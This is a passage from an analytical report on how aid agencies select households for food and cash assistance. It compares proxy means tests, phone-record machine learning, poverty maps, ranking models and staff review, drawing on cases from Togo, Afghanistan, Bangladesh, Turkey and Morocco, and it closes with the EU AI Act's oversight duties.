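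Banks and colleagues report that estimates from this method range from 4 to 28 percent of household income in low- and middle-income countries, apart from three countries where the cost was not statistically significant. An adjustment of that size would lower the figure for the couple with two small children from $100 per person to between $78 and $96. In 8 of 20 countries, allowing for direct costs more than doubled the poverty rate among households with disabled members. Only one of the 75 studies covered the Middle East and North Africa, so these figures are at best a rough guide for Lebanon or Jordan.

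An agency could build such an adjustment into its equivalence scale, but a single figure would fit few families well. In a South African study, yearly costs ranged from $57 for adults with mild psychosocial disabilities to more than $15,000 for people with severe physical disabilities. Costs also depend on what the health system charges. In Turkey, direct costs fell from 51 to 17 percent of household income, a drop researchers attributed to the introduction of universal health insurance. The estimates include medical payments, so an agency that has already deducted those payments would have to avoid counting them twice.

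Like deducting medical payments, the standard-of-living method reflects only what families manage to buy. Mont, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Households' Expenditures on Disability in Africa*, applied it to seven African countries and found low extra costs, but disabled people there do not necessarily need less. *Estimating the extra disability expenditures for the design of inclusive social protection* (2023) explains that spending can fall short of need because the right goods or services may not exist locally, families may not know about them or be able to afford them, and some households withhold money from the disabled person.

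A study in Ireland, included in the review by Banks and colleagues, found that people who received a disability benefit spent an average of $11,240 a year on extra costs but would have needed $14,611, or 30 percent more, to pay for everything they required. This shortfall is probably larger for refugees, who have less money and fewer services.

### What eligibility criteria record

Agencies can also make illness a selection criterion. The sample criteria in WFP's June 2025 advisory to country offices include having a household head with a disability or chronic illness "that prevents them from earning an income", though offices can choose other criteria. This criterion covers lost wages, which already lower a family's income and spending, but not the price of medicine. A father with diabetes who still works does not meet it, however much his insulin costs, and neither does a family with healthy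 parents and a child who needs daily treatment. The Lebanese scorecard was broader because it counted a chronic disease in any household member, but it gave the same points whatever the treatment cost.

Medical costs can also push people into work, which makes their households look less needy. In the survey by Ramadi and colleagues, 20 percent of households with a disabled member named work as their main source of income, compared with 12 percent of typical households. The households with a disabled member were slightly larger, so they may have had more adults able to work. But 73 percent of those with work wanted to give it up if they could, and some said it kept them from caring for their disabled relative.

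A programme can also pay disabled people more once it has selected them. Zambia's Social Cash Transfer, a national programme that provides cash rather than food aid, gives larger payments to households with disabled members to help with direct costs. The extra money means these households need not pay for treatment entirely out of their food money, but it does not help households that the programme has wrongly refused.

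### What a doctor's letter can prove

WFP advises offices to choose criteria that people can observe and that monitoring staff or community members can check. A missing leg is easy to observe and check, but epilepsy, cancer and depression may not be. Medical documents can help with conditions that a visitor cannot see, though each is only partial evidence.

| Document | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
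|---|---|---|
| Doctor's letter | The diagnosis, and perhaps whether the person can work | What the treatment costs and who pays for it |
| Prescription | The medicine and dose that a doctor advised | Whether the family bought it |
| Receipt | What somebody paid on a particular day | Whether the cost will recur, and whether a relative or charity covered it |

Comparing a prescription with pharmacy receipts can provide evidence of treatment that a family could not afford, which would not appear in a spending survey or a deduction for medical payments. For the boy who took his pills every second day, the receipts would account for only half of the prescribed daily dose. A reviewer could ask a pharmacy for the price of the full dose and use that amount instead of what the parent paid.

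The families most in need of this correction may have the fewest documents. To get a letter or prescription, a person has to reach a doctor and often pay for the visit. In every group that Ramadi and colleagues surveyed, people named lack of money as the main barrier to services. The households that needed care for chronic illness and received none would struggle to produce recent documents. Someone who buys a few loose pills at a time may not get a receipt either. If an agency insists on receipts, it will favour families that could pay over those that could not. People can also forge documents, and a doctor who knows that a letter may decide whether a patient gets food aid could find it hard to refuse one.

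An interviewer can collect some information about disability without a doctor's diagnosis. Baliki and colleagues used the Washington Group questions, which ask how much difficulty people have with everyday activities such as seeing or walking. These questions cost little to ask, but applicants could exaggerate their answers. The questions can also miss an illness such as high blood pressure, which may need daily medicine long before it limits everyday activities. For those cases, an agency could accept an old prescription or an empty medicine packet when a family has no recent medical letter. This would probably lead it to approve more false claims, but it would also reach people who are too poor to prove that they are ill.

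## Whether phone records and newer AI close the gaps

An empty medicine packet helps a reviewer because it adds a fact the census did not record. An agency that wants fewer wrong refusals can look for more such facts or fit a better formula to the answers it already has. A better formula is usually cheaper, but those answers limit what it can do.

### The limit on any formula

Even the most capable AI model has to give two families with identical census answers the same score, although one of them may owe a clinic $600. In statistical terms, the variation between households has two parts:

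Var(y) = Var(E[y | x]) + E[Var(y | x)]

Here y is a household's true welfare and x is everything the agency has recorded about it. The first part is the variation in welfare between groups of households with different records. The second is the variation among households whose records are identical, which no model can explain. The highest possible R² is therefore the first part divided by the total.

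In an invented example, two households with cars spend $90 and $130 per person, and two without cars spend $50 and $90. The total variance in spending is 800, and the difference between the group averages of $110 and $70 accounts for 400 of it. If the agency knows only who owns a car, no model can reach an R² above 0.5. If it also learns which household in each pair is repaying a debt, and the debt explains the difference within the pair, the limit rises to 1.

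A better algorithm could help where a real formula may fall short of its limit, but the gains appear to be small. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, tested this in the Cox's Bazar district of Bangladesh. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $300 each to 22,000 households there in 2023, as cash rather than food aid, in communities around the Rohingya camps. The researchers fitted four kinds of model to the same 45 traits and used each to look for the poorest 21 percent of households. The exclusion error was 48 percent with LASSO, 49 percent with ordinary and stepwise regression, and 52 percent with a random forest. Chance alone could produce differences of this size. A much bigger training survey might favour the more flexible models, but an agency would probably gain more from asking better survey questions.

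### How call records become a score

Phone records are the most studied source of new information. Phone companies record the two numbers, the time and the cell tower for each call or text, the length of each call, and when customers buy credit. Researchers first survey a sample of phone users about their spending or possessions, then match the answers to those users' records.

Next they condense each person's records into hundreds of numbers, such as how much credit the person buys at a time and how far they travel between towers. One of these numbers, called entropy, measures how widely someone spreads their calls:

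H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of calls that goes to one contact. Someone who calls two relatives ten times each has an entropy of 0.69, while someone who calls 20 people once each has an entropy of 3.00.

A machine-learning model then identifies which combinations of these numbers go with poverty in the surveyed sample. Many teams use gradient boosting, which adds up a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. Finally, the agency applies the model to every subscriber's records, ranks the subscribers and sets a cutoff. The method is a proxy means test that uses phone habits instead of household traits.

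### Emergency cash in Togo

In April 2020, as lockdowns kept many people from working, Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency programme that provided cash rather than food aid. It paid people about $10 every two weeks through their phones. Togo had no register of poor households, so the government used voter records to identify informal workers around the capital and paid them first.

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) helped extend the programme to poorer rural areas, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units, and then scored phone users there. The budget covered 29 percent of people in those cantons. They tested the result with a phone survey of 8,915 people in the cantons and simulated a national programme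 with data from a field survey of 4,171 people. The table gives the exclusion error in percent when the poorest 29 percent count as in need.

| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 70 | 71 |
| Informal workers (the original rule) | 78 | 76 |
| Poorest prefectures (large areas) | 61 | 55 |
| Poorest cantons (small areas) | 67 | 52 |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68 | 60 |
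| Phone records with machine learning | 53 | 50 |
| Poorest occupations | 59 | 48 |
| Asset index | 70 | 46 |
| Proxy means test | – | 37 |

In the rural programme, the phone model did better than anything else the government could have used at the time. *Poverty Mapping (2026)*, a review of the field, concludes that results like these show the method's potential in crises where other data are missing or out of date. That seems right for Togo in 2020, though the model still missed more than half of the people it was meant to identify. In the national simulation, giving all the money to farm workers would have worked slightly better than using the phone model.

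The rural figure also needs caution because the phone survey could not measure spending. The researchers instead classified people as poor based on their scores on a proxy means test, which accounted for about 48 percent of the variation in spending. They trained the phone model on the same scores. Phone records may contain signs of a debt or a lost job, but a model trained to reproduce a proxy means test is unlikely to detect what the test misses.

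The records also go out of date. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were poor fell by 10 to 14 percent, which nearly cancelled the advantage over choosing people by area.

### Different mistakes in Afghanistan

*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested whether phone records could identify families who qualified for an Afghan government programme in 80 poor villages. The programme ran from 2015 to 2018 and gave ultra-poor families livestock or other productive assets, cash and training rather than food aid. A family qualified if its neighbours ranked it as extremely poor and it met at least three of six criteria, such as having no adult man with an income. The researchers had survey data on 2,814 households and could match 535 to one phone company's records.

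Among the matched households, 146 were ultra-poor. The phone model missed 58 percent of these, compared with 51 percent for an index of possessions, 55 percent for measured spending and 73 percent for a lottery. The differences between the first three methods could be due to chance. The comparison also slightly favours the phone model, because the researchers trained only that method to recognise ultra-poor families.

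By the published percentages, the phone model missed 84 of the 146 ultra-poor households and the asset index missed 75. Both missed the same 43 households, and unrelated errors would overlap by about that many (84 × 75 / 146). The asset index and the spending measure shared 49 misses, compared with the 41 expected from unrelated errors.

Phone records therefore seem to contain information that assets do not, although random error in either method would produce the same pattern. A better test is to combine phone records, assets and spending, which cut the exclusion error to 45 percent. Some of that gain comes from using assets and spending together. With any two sources, a randomly chosen ultra-poor household had a 0.75 or 0.76 chance of ranking as needier than a randomly chosen household that was not ultra-poor. With all three, the chance was 0.78, so the third source added little.

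The results are less encouraging for food aid, because the phone model was no better at finding the hungrier families among the ultra-poor. Those it found scored −0.51 on a food security index, and those it missed scored slightly worse, at −0.58. With the spending measure, the families found were hungrier (−0.83) than those missed (−0.32). Aiken and colleagues write that all three methods tended to miss the better-off among the ultra-poor, but their own figures do not show this for the phone model when food security is the measure.

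### Evidence since 2022

The later results from Bangladesh are weaker. All four phone companies supplied records, and the model drew on 1,578 measures of phone use, but its exclusion error was 68 percent. The exclusion error was 48 percent for the best proxy means test, 74 percent for a ranking by community members and 79 percent for a lottery.

*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared four countries using the same standard procedure. It used surveys of 528 rural people in one Afghan province, 773 people across Côte d'Ivoire, 5,469 in Malawi's five largest cities and 4,345 across Togo. The table shows the range of correlations between predicted and actual values. The last column applies the best correlation to the earlier example of 500 needy households and 500 places, where a lottery would miss 250 of those households.

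| Outcome | Correlation, lowest to highest | Needy households missed at best |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 0.20 to 0.59 | 150 |
| Consumption | 0.09 to 0.54 | 159 |
| Food security | 0.04 to 0.17 | 223 |
| Income | −0.01 to 0.03 | 245 |

Phone records predict lasting wealth fairly well, but agencies can already estimate that from a census. They are close to useless for predicting income and not much better for food security, where the existing formulas are weakest. Accuracy also fell when researchers analyzed rural and urban people separately, because much of what the models detect is the difference between town and country. Accuracy would probably be even lower in a refugee camp.

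Phone records might still show a sudden change, such as when a labourer loses work and stops buying phone credit. The four-country study could not test this because it had only one round of survey data from each country.

The best argument for phone scores is their low cost. For the Afghan programme, Aiken and colleagues estimate that a proxy means test costs about $4 per household and community ranking $2.20, while scoring one more phone costs almost nothing. In the Bangladesh study, they estimate that phone-based selection would do the most good in up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes. These programmes have small budgets relative to the number of households they must screen, so a survey would use up much of the money. The saving shrinks if staff have to visit people to ask for consent to use their records.

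### People whom phone data miss

Nobody without a phone could receive Novissi payments. In the Afghan villages, 72 percent of ultra-poor households owned a phone, compared with 88 percent of other households, so requiring a phone would have excluded a larger share of the ultra-poor. When the researchers added households without phones to the test, the phone method remained comparable to the asset index if those households were ranked first, but did barely better than a lottery if they were ranked last. Ranking them first works only where lacking a phone is a sign of poverty and people cannot easily hide a phone. In the Bangladesh study, only 4 percent of households had no phone, and they were no poorer than the rest.

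Phone records also miss some households that own phones. In Afghanistan, 1,807 surveyed households had a phone but did not match the phone company's records, because they used another network or the phone had been inactive during the six months of data. A refugee who crossed a border last month and bought a local SIM card would have almost no history to score.

Shared phones cause a different error. If a widow borrows her neighbour's handset, her calls become part of the neighbour's record, and she has no record of her own. Within a family, the record may mostly reflect the habits of whoever carries the phone. The Afghan study used the household head's phone if the head had one, and the head was usually a man.

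People may also change how they use their phones once aid depends on it. The Bangladesh model favoured phone owners who made few calls and texts, so an applicant who learned this could call less or move some calls to a second SIM card. Calling less could harm someone who finds day work by phone. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book, reports that families in Kenya put off improving their roofs after people realised that GiveDirectly was using satellite images of roofs to judge need. A complicated model is harder to manipulate but also harder to explain to a rejected family.

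### Judging poverty maps by the decisions they support

Phone and satellite data can also rank areas, as in the first stage in Togo. Researchers often report how closely the resulting maps match a survey on average, but this does not show whether an agency would choose the right places. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of the poorest areas a map would find under a fixed budget. It divides Sri Lanka into 13,985 small areas and uses data from 2012 and 2013.

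With enough money to cover a quarter of the areas, their best models found 83 percent of the poorest quarter, compared with 45 percent for a map of night-time lights. But they defined poverty by an asset index. When they compared that index with an official estimate of consumption poverty for larger divisions, it identified only 17 of the 25 poorest. A map could therefore match the index perfectly and still miss nearly a third of the 25 divisions where people consume least.

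Performance also varied by region. Models trained on eight provinces and tested on the ninth identified 46 percent of the poorest quarter of areas in the Northern Province, compared with 94 percent in the Western Province. Errors were about 11 percent larger in the third of areas that differed most from their neighbours, which include poor areas surrounded by better-off ones. Algama and colleagues propose using the maps to decide where to send survey teams, and say that a low score alone should not exclude a household. This is sensible because survey teams can catch the maps' errors.

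### AllotNet and the order of the queue

Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, addresses the question of whom people think an agency should help first. AllotNet is a small model designed to learn from choices in dilemmas about scarce aid. It gives each option points on seven moral criteria and estimates how much weight people put on each. In the simplest version, the chance that someone chooses option a is:

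P(a) = exp(uₐ) / Σ exp(u)

Here u is an option's weighted total, and the sum covers all the options. If one family's total is 2 and another's is 1, the model predicts that 73 percent of people would help the first. AllotNet mixes eight sets of weights to represent the different priorities that people from different backgrounds can have. Nowak is keeping the seven criteria secret until 2030 to avoid influencing future participants.

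The model has not yet been trained on real people's choices. Nowak generated 104 million responses from simulated participants with known preferences and checked whether the model could recover those preferences. The model passed all 16 checks, which is good evidence that the method can recover preferences of the kind built into the simulation, but it is still unknown what people in Somalia or Bangladesh consider fair.

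Nowak also applied the ranking to four real household surveys. In the next table, households with an FCS below 35 count as in need, and the ranking selects as many households as are in need. The last column, calculated from the survey counts, shows what a lottery would miss.

| Survey | Households | In need | AllotNet's exclusion error | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kismayo, Somalia, 2016 | 1,154 | 56% | 18% | 44% |
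| GIFMM (migrants in Colombia), 2020 | 3,101 | 13% | 31% | 87% |
| Cox's Bazar, 2019 | 3,385 | 16% | 49% | 84% |
| Libya, 2015 | 500 | 4% | 63% | 96% |

The Libyan figure is based on only 19 needy households, so it means little. The FCS is one of AllotNet's inputs, and ranking households by their FCS alone would give an exclusion error of zero on this test, so the other figures are less impressive than they look next to the phone results. After a first run on the same surveys, Nowak also changed how the model weights unreliable data, which lowered the error in Cox's Bazar from 67 to 49 percent. The test therefore cannot show whether AllotNet would find hungry families in a programme that had not already measured what they eat.

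Under Nowak's rule, the system may build a queue for human review but may never reject anyone. The order of the queue still matters. In a simulation with 400,000 synthetic households and $12 million, AllotNet's planning tool gave aid to only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores. The tool ranks households by benefit per dollar, and large families cost more to help. One household with almost no shortfall got a place because a small payment would close its gap. If reviewers work down such a list until the money runs out, a large family near the bottom gets nothing, even though the system never rejected it.

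### Language models in intake and casework

Aid agencies could use language models to collect the missing facts through open questions and documents. An applicant could then describe a debt or a recent illness that no census question covers. Published trials of this in humanitarian programmes are hard to find, and the closest examples from 2025 and 2026 mostly use language models to give people information.

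*HeyFriend Helper* (2026) describes an assistant that directs low-income Chicago residents to services and helps them prepare for job interviews. In early internal tests without detailed instructions, it often strayed off topic and gave long, general answers. It ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so current models may do better. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports on interviews that used a GPT-4o demonstration with ten people who had each been refused SNAP, the main US food benefit, at least once. Such interviews can identify applicants' concerns, but they cannot show whether a model would have corrected the refusals.

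Humanitarian agencies describe more limited uses. Diplomatic Courier's *Tech trends transforming humanitarian aid* reports that the ETC Chatbot has given information to people in crises and collected data in countries such as Libya and Ukraine, and that more use of AI is planned. WFP and the physics laboratory CERN have piloted a tool that looks for anomalies in registrations, which WFP planned to expand in 2026.

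None of these systems decided who was eligible, interviewed applicants for selection or sorted their complaints, though agencies may have run unpublished trials of these uses. A tool that does not decide eligibility can still affect access to aid. If staff suspend a registration because software flagged it as unusual, a family with unusual but real circumstances could lose food while staff investigate.

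A simpler technology may do more about outdated records. *5 innovations transforming how WFP delivers food assistance* describes People Portal, a website where people register themselves and update their information. Two million people in Gaza registered through it in 2025. A family could report a death or a move within days instead of waiting for the next census, though this would affect its score only if WFP recalculated scores from such updates. The family would still need access to a device, and the form would have to ask about what had changed.

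## What staff review adds and what it needs to work

A family could also explain its situation to a member of staff who has the power to correct the result. This review helps a hungry family only if four things are true: the score is missing facts relevant to the family's need, a trained person can find them, that person can judge them well enough to improve on the score, and the judgement can change who gets aid.

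### What could defeat the argument

The claim about missing facts is the safest, because even Lebanon's spending formula left much of the variation between households unexplained. But many refusals involve no missing fact. If a family's score is accurate but places it below the last funded place, a visitor can only confirm that the family is poor.

Finding out the facts is harder. A visitor can ask what a car is for or who pays for the medicine, but learns little if they and the family share no language, or if the family hides its casual earnings as it did in the survey. The answers also go out of date. *ESSN Mid-Term Review 2018/2019* (Maunder, Seyfert and colleagues, 2020) tracked the spending of refugee households in Turkey for a year. By December 2018, 57 percent of those that began in the poorest fifth had moved up, and 56 percent of those that began in the richest fifth had moved down.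 Some of this movement is probably survey error, but a social worker's notes could easily be wrong within months.

Spending among those refugees was also more equal than in any country with comparable World Bank data from 2012 to 2017, so anyone judging their cases had to distinguish between very similar families. Reviewers may also favour people who plead well, or may simply repeat the score on the screen. Only comparing their decisions with measured need can show how often they do.

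Lack of money is the most obvious obstacle to changing the outcome, since WFP offices seldom keep a reserve for families with valid appeals. Some staff also lack authority and can only recommend a change. In Turkey, the software could block the recommendation.

### How many places a review needs

In the earlier example, with 500 needy households and 500 places, the stronger formula excluded 500 households, 115 of them wrongly. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers visit all 500 excluded households, recognise 60 percent of the 115, and mistakenly restore 10 percent of the other 385.

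Wrongly refused households restored: 0.60 × 115 = 69

Other households restored by mistake: 0.10 × 385 = 38.5

The agency then needs about 108 extra places or must remove 108 households from the list. The next table compares the options. The rows that use the ranking rely on the same bell-curve assumptions as before, under which about 44 percent of the 108 households just outside the cutoff and about 56 percent of the 108 just inside it are in need.

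| What the agency does | Needy households served, of 500 | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 385 | 23% |
| Adds 108 places and fills them from the ranking, with no review | 432 | 14% |
| Adds 108 places for the households that reviewers restore | 454 | 9% |
| Restores the same households and removes 108 recipients at random | 371 | 26% |
| Restores them and removes the 108 lowest-priority recipients | 393 | 21% |
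| Reviews recipients too, with the same error rates | 415 | 17% |

With extra places, review brings in 69 more needy households. Most of that gain comes from the extra places, since moving the cutoff alone would have added 47. The reviewers account for the other 22. They might also find families in severe need far down the ranking, whom a small change in the cutoff would not reach.

Without extra places, a review of refused households can do harm. If the agency makes room by removing recipients at random, it drops more needy families than the reviewers found. Removing the lowest-priority recipients instead gives a small gain. The agency does better if reviewers also visit every current recipient. With the same error rates, they would remove 69 households that are not in need and 39 that are, which frees the 108 places. This takes 1,000 visits instead of 500.

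### Where staff enter the process

People can correct a selection at other points besides home visits and appeals. The last column of the table lists what a colleague would need to check the decision later.

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer may decide | What the reviewer should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing criteria | Survey results and views from community meetings | Which traits count and where the cutoff goes | Reasons for the choice and the errors expected |
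| Checking the draft list | Names, file data and scores | Correct an entry or send a case for a visit | The old entry, the new one and the evidence |
| Home visit | Housing, documents and the family's own account | Recommend adding or removing the household | Facts found, the date and who interpreted |
| Protection referral | A danger such as violence, or a child living alone | Refer the person to services and propose aid | Whether the services and the aid followed |
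| Discretionary place | A needy family outside the criteria | Add the family, within a quota | Why the criteria missed it |
| Appeal | The first decision, the objection and any new evidence | Uphold or change the decision | Reasons, and whether the data or the rule was wrong |

Staff affect the most families when they choose the criteria. Before WFP and UNHCR started giving food money by category in Rwanda's refugee camps in 2021, they held 41 community consultations, according to *Mapping of Targeting and Prioritization Approaches* (Collins, 2022), a review of UNHCR's practice. That year they also added a criterion for students living alone, who have little time to earn. Such a change helps every student in that position, including those who would never have appealed.

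At the later stages, much depends on whether the reviewer speaks to the household. Someone who sees only the file and the score can catch a mistyped birth date or a child missing from the record. But if the file contains only the answers that went into the formula, the reviewer has no new information about the family's need. In Egypt, refugees excluded by UNHCR's formula can appeal by updating their registration data, and UNHCR then reassesses their eligibility. That corrects an outdated record but may still miss a debt that the form does not cover. In Rwanda, UNHCR reassesses the household through its casework, and a panel from the two agencies and the government makes the final decision.

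Files are more useful when staff have added notes in their own words. At some registration centres in Turkey, staff had noted when a family was ineligible but particularly vulnerable. Maunder and colleagues report that two of the centres they visited had later searched old applications for these notes and put those families first in line for a visit.

### Turkey's discretionary allowance

Turkey's Emergency Social Safety Net (ESSN) is the best-documented case of local staff adding households that the rules excluded. The programme gave refugees cash for rent, food and other basic needs, so it was not food aid. In 2018 it paid each person 120 lira a month, about $30. WFP ran it from 2016 to 2020 with the Turkish Red Crescent and the family ministry, using European Union money. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) then replaced WFP. Households qualified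 under six rules, such as having four or more children, a disabled member, or at least 1.5 dependents for every able-bodied adult.

These rules missed people such as labourers too old for manual work but not yet 60, and people whose disability rating fell just short of the required 40 percent. In November 2018 the ministry therefore let local welfare offices add households at their own discretion. Each office's additions were limited to 5 percent of the applications it had received by the end of October, for a total of 23,879 places nationwide.

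A social worker visited the family and took notes, then typed the answers into the ministry's database. An algorithm graded the household from A, the most vulnerable, to E, and only grade A households could go forward. The officer then decided whether to propose the family to a board of trustees headed by the district governor. Maunder and colleagues found no case in which a board had refused a proposed family.

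The grade was the main obstacle. Officials said they regularly met very vulnerable families outside grade A, and that in some provinces the algorithm gave nobody that grade. The ministry had designed the tool for Turkish citizens, and it could count donated furniture as a sign of wealth. Staff treated the grade as advice when assessing citizens, but it was a strict condition for refugees, so some offices adjusted the data they entered to get the grade they wanted.

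WFP and the Red Crescent defended the algorithm as a way to keep decisions consistent and accountable. That aim is reasonable, but this arrangement worked against it because once staff change the inputs, the record no longer shows what they found, and nobody can use it to check their judgement. Maunder and colleagues recommended dropping the grade A condition and relying on monitoring instead.

Offices used only a small part of the allowance:

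| Date | Households receiving cash through the allowance | Quota | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 4,538 | 23,879 | 19% |
| March 2020 | 7,087 | 23,879 | 30% |
| March 2022 | 9,694 | 23,879 | 41% |
| August 2022 | 5,012 | 66,373 | 8% |
| January 2023 | 8,104 | 66,373 | 12% |

Some offices lacked staff or transport for the visits. Others thought it unfair to help a few families when so many were poor. Some saved places for new arrivals, as the ministry had advised. Refugees could not apply for the allowance, and the agencies did not publicise it because they feared a rush. A family therefore had a chance only if staff happened to visit it or somebody referred it. By April 2019 the offices had visited 42 percent of applicant households that were not receiving the cash. Few of the organisations that handled protection cases knew the allowance existed.

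The families that staff did add were mostly good choices. *Meta-Analysis of the Impact and Lessons Learned* (2022), by WFP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, found that in early 2020, 47 percent of the added households were below the World Bank's moderate poverty line, compared with 22 percent of all households ineligible under the six rules. WFP's field monitors agreed with 99 percent of the additions.

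Staff did less well when they removed families they judged not vulnerable enough. Of the removed households, 28 percent were below the poverty line, compared with 59 percent of other eligible households, but about half were poor on a broader index that included health and food. The removed families also ate worse than the families staff had added. OPHI and WFP suggest that social workers had overlooked hunger. The timing of the interviews could also explain the difference in diet, because they took place after the removed families had lost the cash and the added families had gained it.

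Only 39 percent of the removed households in that round reported a visit beforehand, compared with 75 percent of the added ones. The monitors disagreed with 38 percent of removals that followed a visit and 73 percent of those that did not. This supports the report's recommendation that no office add or remove anyone without a visit. The evidence is weak, though, because the round covered 74 removed households, and two rounds earlier the monitors had disagreed more often with removals that followed a visit.

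The allowance was too small to have much effect on the programme's overall exclusion error. In a survey in early 2017, the rules excluded 37 percent of extremely poor applicants, and the allowance's planners hoped to bring in three-quarters of them. By November 2018, after the programme had loosened its rules and expanded, the share excluded had already fallen to about 6 percent. It was about 10 percent the following April, when the allowance had reached only 2,531 households, or 0.5 percent of applicants.

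In 2022, another rule change again had more effect than individual decisions. The *ESSN Learning Consolidation Summary Report* (2023), a joint review by the Turkish Red Crescent and IFRC, describes how staff noticed a marked rise in exclusions, used machine learning to measure vulnerability, and set new criteria based on that measure. From July 2022, the programme selected families by a dependency ratio that no longer counted adult women as earners. It also doubled the quota to 10 percent of applications, which had also grown in number. The allowance supported 9,694 households in March but 5,012 by August (IFRC, 2022). Many of the households no longer receiving it now qualified under the ordinary rules.

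The new rule also missed people. IFRC's *Emergency Social Safety Net (ESSN)* (2023), a monthly report, describes a single mother with a young daughter and an adult son. The family did not qualify, presumably because the son counted as an earner. Red Crescent field staff came across them and pressed the local office, which gave the family a discretionary place.

### Morocco's scorecard and committee

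At UNHCR's office in Morocco, staff make the final decision and use the score to inform it. The programme pays 800 to 1,200 dirhams a month towards housing as well as food. The office had 18,765 refugees and asylum seekers on its register in early 2022, few enough for staff to assess each case individually.

For years social workers assessed people who asked for help, and a Protection Committee decided who got it. Collins reports that decisions varied with the experience and outlook of the staff involved, that regions had no common tool, and that the committee looked at one person's vulnerability instead of the whole household's means. In 2021 the office began testing a scorecard that covers debts, meals, rent, school attendance, safety and health insurance. A high score brings six to nine months of cash and a moderately high one brings three.

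The committee still decides, using both the score and the social worker's recommendation. This helped refugees from Darfur who were sleeping on the street. They scored low because UNHCR had designed the card mainly for people in rented rooms. The committee could approve them anyway, whereas in Turkey a low grade would have disqualified them.

In the test, the scorecard and the old committee procedure gave the same answer in 74 percent of cases. How good that is depends on how many people each method approved. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

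κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If both methods approved half of the applicants, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, and κ would be 0.24/0.50 = 0.48, which is moderate. If both approved 80 percent, chance agreement would be 68 percent and κ would be only 0.06/0.32 = 0.19. Neither figure would show which method was right. An agency can also check its reviewers against each other by having two of them assess the same families separately and calculating κ for their decisions.

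Morocco also makes room for new cases by limiting cash aid to nine months at most. The office can support only about 1,000 cases a month, and it raises or lowers the qualifying score to fit its budget. A family may lose its cash while still poor, and a newcomer in urgent need may have to wait for someone else's term to end.

### Staff, training and cost

Turkish social workers estimated that they could make 15 to 20 home visits a day when the homes were close together. In an eight-hour day, each family would get 24 to 32 minutes, including travel. That is enough time to look at a flat and ask about work, but probably not to go through medical receipts or win the trust of someone who is hiding a violent relative.

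Even at this pace, one person would need about 1,700 to 2,200 working days to visit all 33,341 Lebanese households that WFP dropped from its food parcels in the 2024 selection. A team of 20 would need four to five months. One Turkish welfare office had received about 20,000 refugee files on top of 60,000 for Turkish citizens, with no additional staff.

The Red Crescent lent the offices vehicles, drivers and 178 interpreters, but this did not solve the main problem, because both sides insisted that trained social workers make the visits. Interpreters were still scarce, and some visitors asked the family's own children to translate. A mother is unlikely to discuss abuse or a frightening diagnosis through her child. Training also has to cover the form. Staff who knew it well filled it in at the office from their notes, which saves time but makes it easier to lose a detail or adjust an answer.

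The visits may still cost much less than the aid that follows. Altındağ and colleagues used a price of $25 per survey visit in Lebanon. At that price, the 500 visits in the example would cost $12,500, or about $180 for each of the 69 wrongly refused households that reviewers find. If the aid were Lebanese food parcels for families of four, worth about $64 a month, the 108 extra places would cost roughly $83,000 a year. Real reviews would cost more than survey visits because the agency would also pay for interpreters and second opinions. But on these figures, an agency should probably budget for the extra places before it hires reviewers.

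### What the rules require

In its 2021 targeting guidance, WFP defines two kinds of check. Validation tests a selection method before the office adopts it. Verification, which can include home visits, checks that the intended recipients are the ones getting the aid. Neither is designed to find a wrongly refused family, because validation tests the method and verification starts from the list of people selected. WFP also recommends a working group for each selection exercise, chaired by a senior manager such as the deputy country director.

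WFP tightened its requirements in 2025 with a targeting assurance framework, a set of measures that country offices must follow in all operations. According to WFP's strategic evaluation, the framework requires managers and programme staff to take part in selection decisions from an early stage. The evaluators found that offices often fell short of these standards. For example, most offices had procedures for checking eligibility, but there was little evidence that staff carried out enough checks. Complaint channels also rarely worked as a way to appeal decisions.

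In 2022, the heads of the UN agencies endorsed principles for the ethical use of artificial intelligence. Under these principles, people should oversee AI systems and be able to override them, and decisions affecting fundamental rights need human intervention. Refusing food to a hungry family plausibly counts as such a decision. But each agency decides the details of review, and a family refused food cannot enforce the principles in court.

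The European Union's AI Act is more specific. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting for them, use them to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. An authority that uses such a system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. These overseers must understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to disregard or reverse its output. People subject to a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Turkey's grade A condition would be hard to reconcile with these duties, since an officer who disagreed with the algorithm had no proper way to overrule it.

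Those oversight duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment adopted this year moved the date for benefit systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties themselves are unchanged, and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU has mostly given itself more time. The law takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

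Even then, the Act will have little direct effect on food aid. It covers systems supplied or used in the EU, or whose output is used there, and a system that lists families in Lebanon or Bangladesh normally meets none of these conditions. The Act's definition of AI also excludes rules written entirely by people, so it would probably not cover an expert scorecard, though it might cover a formula with weights estimated from data.

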